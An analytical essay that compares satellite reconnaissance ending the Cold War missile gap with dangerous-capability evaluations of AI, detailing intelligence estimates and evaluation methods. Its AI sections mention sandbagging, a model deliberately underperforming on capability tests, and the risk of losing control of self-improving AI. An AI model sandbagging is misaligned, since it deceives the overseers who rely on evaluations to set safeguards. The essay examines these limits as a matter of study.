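# Satellite reconnaissance in the missile gap and dangerous-capability evaluations of AI: a comparison

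## What is being compared?

The missile gap was a supposed Soviet lead over the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to an American city. Many Americans in and out of government believed in it from 1957 until 1961, when satellite photographs and other new intelligence showed that it did not exist. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon. Reconnaissance satellites were new in 1960, and within about a year they had largely ended the argument over Soviet missiles. Evaluations are also new, and people who work on AI disagree about how much they can settle.

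### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test flight of an ICBM, and that autumn the Soviet Union put the first two artificial satellites, Sputnik I and II, into orbit. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history, dates the alarm in Washington from those months. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, added to it by boasting that his country was mass-producing the missiles. A large Soviet lead would have put American bombers, and with them much of the American ability to strike back, at risk of destruction on the ground. Early in 1960 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their agreed written judgement. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, forecast 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers (pads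 or silos from which a crew can fire a missile) by the middle of 1961. The later count for that date was 4. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs and reports from a Soviet colonel who spied for the West had led the agencies to drop from their estimates a Soviet lead that had never existed.

The Soviet Union was a closed country, and nobody in the West had seen a large missile force there. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the gap as a comparison between American missile strength as then planned and reasonable but wrong estimates of future Soviet strength. The dispute was nonetheless about a simple quantity, the number of Soviet launchers, which anyone able to look at enough of the country could count.

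### Dangerous-capability evaluations

The AI models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data. Their developers choose the data and the training method but do not program each ability individually, so they have no complete list of what a model can do and find out by testing it. Most tests concern useful abilities, such as writing software or answering medical questions. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could do serious damage. Developers run these evaluations on their own models, and government institutes and independent organisations also evaluate some of them.

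The tester begins with a harm and works out which tasks someone would have to complete to cause it. The tester cannot stage the real attack, and so builds stand-in tasks, gives them to the model and grades the results. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that this step assumes results on the stand-in tasks carry over to the real ones. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard set on computer security, a tester can expect about the same score on further questions from that set. A real attacker's problems do not come from the set, and the model may do better or worse on them.

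In biology, a tester might describe a failed attempt to grow a virus in the laboratory and ask the model what went wrong. A correct answer shows practical knowledge that beginners usually lack, but it doesn't show that a beginner using the model could do the laboratory work successfully. To test that, researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. This requires two groups of people and a laboratory, and is slow and expensive.

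Computer security allows more direct tests, because a tester can let a model attack a real program on an isolated machine and see whether it gets in. A set of tests called CyberSecEval 2 includes programs with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an attacker write data beyond the memory meant to hold it. When the tests were new, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited 5% of these flaws. In Project Naptime, security researchers at Google then gave the same model better tools and a better working routine. Barnett and Thiergart report that it then exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Only the elicitation had changed, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to get a model's best performance.

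To test whether a model can automate AI research, a tester might give it the code that trains a small language model and several hours on a powerful computer, then compare its improvements to the code with a human engineer's. This skill counts as dangerous, though it harms nobody directly, because AI systems that help to build better AI systems could make progress much faster, with each generation speeding up work on the next. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe such a cycle and think its early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. They also fear that people could lose control of the AI systems the cycle produces.

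Scores on these tests matter because developers have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. An evaluation is the usual way to find out whether a new model has reached one. However, a test can become saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them or rule anything out. If every new model gets nearly full marks on a virology quiz, the developer can no longer use the quiz to argue that a model knows too little to be dangerous. A capable model could also get a low score by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities.

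### The missile gap as a warning about AI

People who cite the missile gap in arguments about AI have mostly been thinking about China. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a 2022 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared it to the fear of a Nazi atomic bomb that led many scientists to join the Manhattan Project. Germany had decided against an all-out effort in 1942, and the Soviet lead in missiles was imaginary. Both times, gifted and well-meaning experts believed they were in a race, called for a sprint and took part in it. One of them was Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, who later called his part in the missile build-up the greatest mistake of his life. According to the article, ICBMs arrived sooner because of the sprint, and so did a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

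The article advised readers to be just as suspicious of talk of an "AI gap" with China. It cited the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that its rivals may then spend heavily pursuing something nobody has. Khrushchev's boasts had much the same effect. As evidence against the supposed gap, the *Bulletin* listed American and allied strength in advanced chip supply, influential research and talent. In 2022 this was fair evidence about the inputs to AI development, but it didn't show what any Chinese model could do, and the article itself acknowledged that software may be harder to verify than traditional weapons.

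Other writers put more weight on motive. *Do We Have an AI Gap?*, a column for the trade site Techstrong.ai, describes the missile gap as a way to rally the public and justify large defence budgets, and notes that the money had been spent by the time historians questioned the gap. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China is not a race and would not be worth running if it were. They are criticising American policy. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race" and used it to press for removing barriers to innovation.

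There is also an older doubt about whether AI is comparable to missiles. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the scholarly literature, found broad agreement that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many peaceful uses, though that competition could include an arms race in military applications. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the interviewer asked the political scientist Michael Horowitz which AI evaluation would convince him that he was seeing the next stealth bomber or the next nuclear weapon. Horowitz thought this was the wrong way to look at AI, since it is "not a specific widget".

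He is surely right that no test will produce a single figure for a country's strength in AI, as a count of launchers roughly did for ICBMs. The objection is weaker for narrower questions, such as whether a particular model can help a beginner grow a particular virus. That question has an answer, whatever else people use the model for.

### Correcting an error in either direction

Writers who invoke the missile gap warn against overestimating a rival. The warning is sound, but it is no help in identifying which fears are exaggerated. A sceptic would have been right about Soviet ICBMs in 1960 but wrong about the Soviet atomic bomb in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its bomb the next year, well before the date American intelligence had thought most likely. The *Bulletin* article allows for this by calling for vigorous intelligence collection as well as cool heads.

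The evidence that ended the missile gap lowered some estimates of Soviet missile strength but not others. In September 1961 the agencies issued a revised estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), that sharply cut their figure for Soviet ICBMs. The same new information strongly supported their existing figure for the shorter-range missiles that threatened Europe, and they concluded that Soviet planners wanted more of those missiles than the agencies had supposed. The evidence was therefore more informative than a general tendency to lower estimates would have been.

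AI models can also be overrated or underrated. A government that overrates a foreign model may start an unnecessary race, and a regulator that overrates a domestic one may forbid something harmless. A developer that underrates its own model may release it to people who will use it to kill. When outsiders cannot access a model, they may not know whether they are overrating or underrating it. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec says that China runs models that are not public, so the real gap in ability "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". Rendall and colleagues warn that this sort of uncertainty could lead to war. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", they write, and two governments could each enter a conflict expecting to win.

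An evaluation measures one model against a set of tasks, not a gap between countries. It can inform a comparison between countries only if someone can test the best models of both. The nearest equivalent to the number of Soviet launchers is therefore what a single model can do, and whether that is enough to cause severe harm. The question is whether evaluations can correct a mistaken belief about this, upwards or downwards, as reconnaissance corrected the estimates of 1960.

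There is a good case that they can, and better than a satellite could. Testers have the model itself, whereas American analysts in those years never had a Soviet missile to test and had to reason from photographs, intercepted signals and agents' reports. A tester with proper access can run a model thousands of times, vary the question, give it new tools and start again from the same state. Barnett and Thiergart, critics of heavy reliance on evaluations, point out that testers may also get versions without safety training, or may train a model specifically to display a dangerous ability. They accept that success on a task proves the model can do it. They also accept that where the worry is misuse by people, a test needs to show only what an attacker could get out of the model, not its full potential. In principle, a tester with better skills and access than any attacker could establish that.

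The case against the comparison begins with the fact that an evaluation relies on the model's own behaviour for evidence, whereas a launch pad looks the same whether or not a satellite is overhead. Soviet crews who wanted to hide a pad had to do it themselves. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or it may be sandbagging, meaning that it is deliberately underperforming. The testers may also have used poor tools, as the first users of CyberSecEval 2 did with GPT-4 Turbo, or chosen a poor stand-in for the real task. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, at least while testers judge by behaviour alone. If that is right, evaluations can correct people who think a model is too weak to be dangerous, but are much less able to correct people who overestimate the danger, which was the error in 1960.

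Much therefore depends on how close good elicitation can get to the limit of what a model can do, and on whether testers can tell when they are close.

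## How did reconnaissance end the missile gap?

In the late 1950s, American analysts looked for Soviet missile sites and found none outside the test ranges. They could not tell whether none existed or they had looked in the wrong places, and they had to rely on inference until the summer of 1961. Someone testing an AI model for a dangerous ability faces a similar problem.

### Estimates without direct evidence

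The alarm began in November 1957, when the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces the 500 to a forecast about bombers. Air Force intelligence officers had calculated that the Soviet Union would need about 500 long-range bombers to attack all the American targets it presumably wanted to hit. They also assumed that a factory in Moscow built its Bison bombers in batches of ten, which made 500 look achievable. Economists at the CIA studied photographs of the aircraft and saw tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. This showed that the factory built bombers in batches of five, so the Soviet Union was building only about half as many as the Air Force believed.

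After Sputnik went up, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast. By Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence kept the figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". Hardly anyone on either side of the argument had questioned the belief behind the number, that Soviet leaders wanted a force able to cripple the United States.

The agencies had better evidence about the missile itself. American radar in Turkey tracked the tests, and analysts worked out the missile's approximate size, weight and accuracy from intercepted signals. They could also count the tests. By August 1958 the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs, which was surprisingly few. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, thought this could not be right, since in his company's experience a missile needed at least twenty test flights before it was ready for use. He told Allen Dulles, the director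 of the CIA, that Dulles's staff were misleading him. A committee searched for tests the agencies had missed and found none. Over the following months Dulles and his staff reluctantly accepted the count and recognized that the forecast was wrong.

A panel of engineers and military officers reviewed the Soviet missile tests again in August 1959. According to Parkinson and Potter, its members had expected 30 to 40 test flights by then, but there had been 25. They concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not the crash effort the agencies had suspected in 1957. They still allowed for 400 to 500 Soviet missiles by late 1962. They could judge how development was going from the number of tests, but they had to guess how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy.

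Analysts based their guesses about the Soviet missile force partly on factory output. The agencies' forecasts of early 1960 assumed one missile factory at the low end and two at the high end. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agencies' joint estimate of that June, calculated that one large factory might have reached 10 to 15 missiles a month by mid-1960 and finished 200 to 300 by mid-1961. After subtracting missiles for tests and other uses, the analysts had 125 to 200 left for the operational force. They did not know which factory it was, but they thought it was probably in the city of Kuybyshev and had narrowed the candidates to a few large plants.

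Soviet statements seemed to confirm that such a factory existed. When Khrushchev announced early in 1959 that mass production had begun, the CIA's missile analysts accepted it as fact. The agencies also noted that in late 1960 he privately told officials from other communist countries that 300 missiles would be enough to destroy the United States.

That was roughly what Soviet planners ought to want, judging by the analysts' own calculations. About 50 launchers would be enough to hit the 25 principal American metropolitan areas. About 100 could severely damage the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, and about 200 could also damage the less protected American missile sites. The analysts warned that they could not tell from these calculations how large a force the Soviet Union was aiming for, but they judged that it was building towards several hundred launchers.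 All of this evidence concerned what the Soviet Union could build or might want, and nobody had seen a launcher in the field.

The estimate of February 1960, NIE 11-8-59, was the first to use missiles on launchers as the main measure of Soviet strength. Parkinson and Potter compare its forecasts with the launcher count that analysts established later in the 1960s.

| Date | Later count | Joint estimate | Air Force |
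|---|---|---|---|
| January 1960 | – | 10 | 10 |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Air Force disagreed with the other agencies only about later years. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, believed that the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority and would not stop at a force large enough to deter an attack.

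The agencies' worst mistake was to infer, from continued Soviet testing of the missile Americans called the SS-6, that wide deployment would follow. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few. The missile worked well, but it was better as a space rocket than as a weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds and was roughly twice the size of an Atlas. It had to be moved by railway, and crews could not store fuel in it for long.

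### The search of 1960

Dulles defended the new estimate at a hostile Senate hearing in January 1960 and came away angry. His staff had to tell him that they had not identified any Soviet ICBM launch sites in the field. The Air Force had a long list of suspected sites but had not shared the evidence behind it. Colonel Earl McFarland, the Air Force officer who chaired the interagency missile committee, in effect summoned his own service to produce the evidence.

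A working group then reviewed about 95 locations and reported in April. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It rated no others probable and four possible: an older test range at Kapustin Yar, and Plesetsk, Polyarnyy Ural and Ust'-Ukhta. It could not decide about twelve more, and considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out. A permanent group with an Air Force chairman repeated the review that summer. One member, an analyst at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, described the work in the agency's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981). The group met almost daily and reviewed about six places a day. In September it too could confirm only Tyuratam.

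Officials drew opposite conclusions from this. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on the problem, had asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles. Inlow estimated from their answers that a force of 500 would have required up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Work on that scale should have left traces even in a closed country. Air Force officers replied that the agencies were missing the evidence. According to Kaplan, some at the Strategic Air Command gave briefings meant to prove that the Soviet Union was hiding its missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

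The claim about monasteries was fanciful, but the Air Force's concern about coverage was reasonable. The best photographs came from the U-2, a high-flying spy plane, which had not flown over large parts of the Soviet Union. Bird and Bird say that only full coverage of all potential launch sites could prove there was no widespread deployment. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 whose targets included Plesetsk and another suspected site at Yur'ya. The flights over the Soviet Union then ended, making full coverage less likely.

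The next joint estimate, in August 1960, had thirty-six dissenting footnotes. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 150 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, the Air Force expected 200, and the Army and Navy expected 50. Each service's figure suited its budget, since a large Soviet force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles, while a small one would leave more money for soldiers and ships. The Army and Navy were closest to the truth, but their interest in a low figure gave their rivals an obvious reason to discount it.

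### New evidence, August 1960 to May 1961

Corona was a secret satellite programme to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. The satellites dropped exposed film to Earth in a capsule, which an aircraft tried to catch on the way down. The first success came in August 1960, on what the mapping society ASPRS counts as the ninth attempted reconnaissance mission. The capsule held 20 pounds of film, with more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had produced.

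The first film provided no direct evidence about ICBM deployment. The next successful mission, in December, brought back the first satellite pictures of an ICBM site, though they were much less sharp than a U-2's. Proctor and Inlow's team used the new photography in a report on Plesetsk, but the agencies could not confirm launchers there. In a joint estimate that month, those who believed the Soviet force was large and scattered still argued for that view. The estimate that ended the missile gap came more than a year after the first film.

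Meanwhile, analysts were learning that the SS-6 had a successor. On 25 October 1960 Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash the day before. American analysts already knew that something odd had happened at Tyuratam. An unusual number of aircraft then flew there from Moscow and Dnepropetrovsk, and launches stopped for three months. Agents later reported an explosion that killed or injured hundreds of people. According to Parkinson and Potter, analysts gradually worked out that an ICBM other than the SS-6 had blown up at its first launch from Tyuratam.

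Flights in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union was testing a new missile, which Americans named the SS-7. It was smaller than the SS-6, could be stored with its fuel inside and needed far fewer support facilities. Analysts now had a reason to expect few SS-6 launchers, because Soviet leaders might be waiting for a better weapon. Until then, Soviet secrecy had seemed necessary to explain the failure to find launch sites.

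Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. In a report of 16 May, the CIA recorded his view that the missile gap was a hoax. Penkovsky said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme but had practically nothing. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because its whole economy served the effort. When Inlow read the first report, he recognised that the evidence of deployment found in three years of urgent searching "really hadn't been much".

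The agencies were not willing to overturn an estimate on one man's word. A footnote in the joint estimate of June 1961 reports information from "clandestine channels", probably Penkovsky's, that Soviet claims to have hundreds of ICBMs were for the moment "idle talk". In the main text, the agencies put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers.

### From 50–100 launchers to 10–25

Most of the estimated 50 to 100 launchers were an allowance for what the agencies had not seen. In June they thought their direct evidence supported a minimum of two to four operational sites, typically with four or six launchers each, which comes to between 8 and 24 launchers. They nevertheless assumed 10 to 15 sites in their estimate. In the CIA text, the analysts justified the difference by their sense of the programme's pace and their judgement of what their coverage was likely to have missed. They admitted they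 could not say whether they had found so little because of poor coverage and Soviet security, or because there was little to find.

Three groups dissented in June. The Army and Navy estimated "a few" launchers, because they thought American intelligence would have noticed the major construction needed for such a bulky missile. The State Department preferred 75 to 125. It also wanted the estimate to include the largest force that the evidence could not rule out, which it put at 200 launchers, because policymakers had to prepare for that too. The Air Force estimated at least 120 and argued that, given Soviet secrecy, the agencies could not expect to identify more than a small part of the programme. None of them had found a confirmed site in the field, and they disagreed about what that implied about the size of the Soviet force.

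Corona photographs from that summer led the agencies to lower their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. By September, analysts had positively identified three ICBM complexes under construction, at Yur'ya and Yoshkar-Ola north-east of Moscow and at Verkhnyaya Salda in the Urals. They thought there might be a fourth near Kostroma. The Office of the Historian has published the revised estimate, with some passages still secret.

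Analysts recognised the new complexes by comparing them with the test range at Tyuratam, which had two kinds of launch pad. The pads at Areas A and B were massive, and trains brought the SS-6 directly to them. Area C had a pair of simpler pads that missiles reached by road, with some of the supporting equipment on vans. The new complexes also had paired pads with road access, and they closely resembled Area C. Analysts concluded from the dimensions of the equipment and the record of test flights that Soviet engineers had designed Area C for a smaller missile that was still in testing. The new complexes were therefore ICBM sites, but they probably could not become fully operational until the new missile was ready, which the agencies expected in the latter half of 1962.

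Analysts would have learned much less from the satellite photographs without the other evidence. From years of monitoring Tyuratam, they knew what pattern to look for and knew that a new missile was being tested. A clandestine source had also learned that Soviet leaders wanted a less bulky ICBM.

The photographs also showed how far construction had got. Yur'ya, the most advanced of the new complexes, had eight launchers in four pairs, all unfinished. Judging by its size and condition, analysts thought work had begun in the autumn of 1959 and would finish early in 1962. Yoshkar-Ola was many months behind.

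The agencies then had to consider what they had not photographed. They estimated that they had good intelligence coverage of more than 50% of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely, well short of the full coverage that Bird and Bird consider necessary. However, the search did more than check old suspicions. Two of the five confirmed or possible complexes, Yoshkar-Ola and Kostroma, were in places that nobody had suspected, and many of the suspected places turned out to have no missile complex.

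The range of 10 to 25 reflected the remaining uncertainty. At the low end, the Soviet Union could fire a few missiles from Tyuratam and from one operational complex, perhaps Plesetsk. The high end also allowed for a few operational SS-6 complexes that the agencies had not detected. A similar allowance had accounted for most of the June estimate. In September the agencies could keep it small because they had searched more of the country and knew why the Soviet Union might have deployed few SS-6s.

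The later count was four launchers, below even the new range. According to an intelligence estimate published by the State Department, the Soviet Union deployed the SS-6 at only one complex, Plesetsk. Analysts did not firmly identify it as an SS-6 site until a satellite photographed it in 1962. The agencies thus closed the missile gap before confirming the one operational site. They had found that the other large sites were unfinished and that little room was left for a hidden force.

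They also used the state of construction to forecast the number of launchers in mid-1963. For the high estimate, they assumed that the Soviet Union was building eight complexes of eight launchers each and would start four more by the end of the year, adding 96 launchers to a current force of 25. For the low estimate, they assumed six complexes under way and two more to come, adding 64 launchers to a current force of 10. After rounding, the forecast was 75 to 125 launchers. The later count for mid-1963 was 91.

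### The Air Force dissent

The Air Force did not accept the new figure. Its intelligence chief believed the Soviet Union had about 50 operational launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 in mid-1963. He gave four reasons, one of which is still secret. The other three were that the Soviet Union was still firing the SS-6, that its crews might be able to adapt the new pads to launch it, and that its aggressive foreign policy suggested a substantial force. He added that the SS-6 had been ready for deployment for more than 18 months.

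The other agencies agreed that the pads could be adapted, but thought this would require new equipment for checking, handling, erecting and fuelling the missile. The Soviet Union might have done this if it had foreseen a long delay in the new missile well in advance. The argument from foreign policy was weaker, because a government with few missiles also has reason to act as if it had many, as Khrushchev had done for years.

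The Air Force had nevertheless lowered its own estimate by more than half in three months.

| Estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1961, joint | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, State Department | 75–125 | 200–450 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| September 1961, joint | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
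| Later count | 4 | 91 |

The Army and Navy's June estimate was right about 1961, although they made it without the summer's photographs. They reasoned that a large building programme would have been noticeable. This was a good argument, but it did not persuade the other agencies. The September estimate was closer than theirs for mid-1963.

### How the public learned

The estimate of 21 September was top secret, but four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop reported its main finding in the *Washington Post*. He wrote that the maximum Soviet force was now "well under 50" ICBMs, too few for a surprise attack on the United States. Alsop had been one of the most vocal in warning of a missile gap. *The Growing Missile Gap*, an article from the height of the alarm, repeats his earlier forecast that in 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 ICBMs and the United States 70.

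Senior officials had doubted the gap for some months. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. They were comparing the two countries' strategic weapons as a whole, including their explosive power and reliability. McNamara told reporters the same, which embarrassed the White House because President Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. Gilpatric remembered the episode as brief, calling it "a 3-day wonder".

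The considered public statement came on 21 October, when Gilpatric spoke to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. President Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. Time's *Our Real Strength* reproduces long passages. Gilpatric said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and many more medium ones able to reach the Soviet Union, and that even after a surprise attack it could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. He spoke of "the hard facts of United States nuclear superiority". He hinted at how the government knew about Soviet forces but did not explain it. A news report in Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed* quotes him as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

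Besides correcting the record, the speech had a diplomatic purpose. The Soviet Union was then putting pressure on the Western position in Berlin, and Gilpatric later confirmed, in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), that the speech was related both to Berlin and to discussions with the NATO allies. Khrushchev's threats were less effective once he knew that Washington no longer believed his claims about Soviet missiles.

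### Why the evidence was decisive

Five conditions made the evidence of 1961 decisive. Each of them may or may not hold when someone tests an AI model.

- There was a signature that stood for the capability. A Soviet crew could not fire an ICBM without a launcher, and the launchers of the time needed large fixed sites with rail spurs, support buildings and paired pads. The test range showed analysts what such a site looked like. The evidence they had used earlier was further removed from what they wanted to know. The Soviet Union could test a missile that it did not mean to deploy, and have factory space that it did not use.

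- The agencies knew their coverage. They had worked out which regions suited ICBMs, and by September they could say that they had searched more than half of the likely area. They could then make a limited allowance for the rest. In June, with large areas unexamined, they had been unable to say how much it meant that they had found nothing, and their estimates ranged from "a few" launchers to at least 120.

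- Concealment did not work. The Soviet Union withheld the names of its test ranges, moved missile equipment at night, harassed Western observers and gave missile troops false addresses for their telegrams. It placed the complexes in wooded country, where people on the ground could not see them. These measures had been effective against travellers and diplomats, but they could not hide several square miles of cleared land and concrete from a camera overhead.

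- The Soviet force changed slowly. A launch complex took 18 months to two years to build, so a photograph from July 1961 was still informative the following winter. A site that was half-built when the satellite passed could not be in service a month later. This also allowed the agencies to forecast the force of mid-1963 with fair accuracy, though they declined to give numbers for later years, when the size of the force would depend on decisions that Soviet leaders might not yet have made.

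- People believed those who had read the evidence. Eisenhower's officials had also denied that there was a missile gap, but their critics in the Senate did not know about the U-2 and took them for knaves or fools. By September 1961 analysts from rival agencies had examined the same sites together, and the Air Force, which had most to gain from a large Soviet threat, had cut its own figure. The officials who announced the result served a president who had campaigned on the missile gap, and it was awkward for them to say that it did not exist. They could not publish the photographs, so the public had to take their word for it.

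## What could the satellites not settle?

In September 1961 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, which fitted the later count of 91 that Parkinson and Potter report. Over the next decade satellites photographed Soviet missile sites more often and more clearly, yet the agencies' long-range forecasts got worse. In 1976 two groups of analysts with access to the same evidence disagreed sharply about what the Soviet Union wanted its missiles for.

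### Launchers nobody had started

That forecast was accurate because it rested mainly on launchers already under construction, and analysts used the same method in October 1963. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), in Foreign Relations of the United States, reports that the agencies had identified 18 complexes with about 220 launchers at various stages of construction, and expected 205 to 235 to be in service by mid-1964. The force levelled off at 209, according to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*.

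For the same document's 1969 forecast, the analysts had to predict how many launchers Soviet leaders would decide to build. They noted that Khrushchev seemed to want more money for the civilian economy, and that missile defence and space projects would compete for skilled workers. They also saw no sign that the Soviet Union wanted to match the American total of missiles and bombers. They predicted 400 to 700 launchers, but the later count was 858. Garthoff's comparison shows larger errors in the years that followed.

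| Forecast made | Date forecast | Launchers expected | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | 91 |
| October 1963 | Mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | Mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figure, expected the Soviet Union to have no more than 900 launchers in 1970. The analysts of 1965 explicitly assumed that the Soviet Union wanted "a satisfactory deterrent", and a few hundred protected missiles would have been enough for that. Garthoff finds this reasoning hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had already chosen to build more than 1,000 ICBMs.

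The 1964 forecast also came at an unlucky time. The CIA's *NIE 11-8-64*, dated 8 October 1964, predicted a force of "some hundreds" of launchers by the end of the decade. Within a week, Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from power. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the new leaders tried to end his restraint on military spending, and American analysts failed to recognise how much these leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

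The satellites recorded the build-up as it happened. Corona had been tracking a new type of single, widely spaced silo since early 1964, as David notes in *Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief* (2016). Analysts could spot a silo soon after digging began, but they could not tell from the images how many more silos Soviet leaders would order.

### Did American officials always exaggerate?

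By the early 1970s many critics of American defence policy believed that officials always overestimated Soviet forces and that these mistakes drove the arms race. The missile gap was their best example. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this belief in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared the 51 long-range predictions in the defence secretary's annual statements from 1962 onwards with what the Soviet Union had deployed by 1972. The predictions covered ICBMs, submarine missiles, and heavy and medium bombers.

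Each prediction was a range. The low end never exceeded the true figure, the middle exceeded it twice, and the high end reached it only nine times. For ICBMs, the middle of the range averaged 67% of the number the Soviet Union deployed. Wohlstetter thought this average made the forecasts look better than they were, because much of each total consisted of launchers already finished or under construction when officials made the prediction. So he also compared the predicted increase with the actual one. The ICBM force grew by about three times as much as officials had expected, and the submarine missile force by about twice as much.

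He had left out of the 51 the short-term forecasts, in which officials estimated how many of the launchers already started would be complete by a given date. These were very accurate, on average 3% too low for ICBMs and 2% too high for submarine missiles. Officials had more trouble forecasting launchers that had not yet been started.

Wohlstetter thought the embarrassment of the missile gap had pushed officials towards underestimating instead. When work on one type of missile stopped, perhaps because of the winter or because a better model was nearly ready, they also mistook the pause for a sign that the programme was levelling off. His figures refute the claim that officials always exaggerated, but they are weaker evidence that officials generally underestimated. Most of the 51 predictions concerned the same few years and relied on the same belief about Soviet aims, so they were not independent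 tests.

Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, wrote the best-known reply to Wohlstetter. His grandson, in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke 2019), says that the elder Warnke did not dispute Wohlstetter's scholarship. He compared the two countries to apes on a treadmill and thought a lead in numbers was worthless to either side, so an accurate count would not have changed his mind.

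A former science adviser to President Eisenhower did dispute the record, in The New York Review of Books, while negotiators were finishing the SALT II treaty. He wrote that the Soviet threat had seldom turned out greater than the worst case in the estimates. That is hard to reconcile with Wohlstetter's count of launchers, and he conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated how many silos the Soviets were building in the late 1960s. His better examples concern what Soviet weapons could do.

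Satellites could not settle the purpose of the Tallinn system, a network of defensive missile sites that spread across the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. Analysts knew where the sites were but disagreed about whether the missiles could shoot down ICBMs or only aircraft. The CIA gradually decided that the system was meant to stop aircraft, while the Defense Intelligence Agency insisted that it was meant to stop missiles. Garthoff traces part of the mistaken belief in a missile defence to American bomber tactics. Strategic Air Command bombers planned to fly in low, so some analysts could not see why anyone would build a high-altitude weapon against them and concluded that it must have another purpose. These analysts gave too little thought to the other air forces around the Soviet border. Meanwhile the Pentagon used the supposed missile defences to justify putting several independently aimed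 warheads on each American missile.

### Missile accuracy

By the mid-1970s nobody seriously disputed the number of Soviet ICBMs. The new question was whether they could destroy the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles in their silos. This depended heavily on accuracy, because a silo can survive anything but a very close explosion. Halving a warhead's miss distance is about as effective against a hardened target as making the warhead eight times more powerful.

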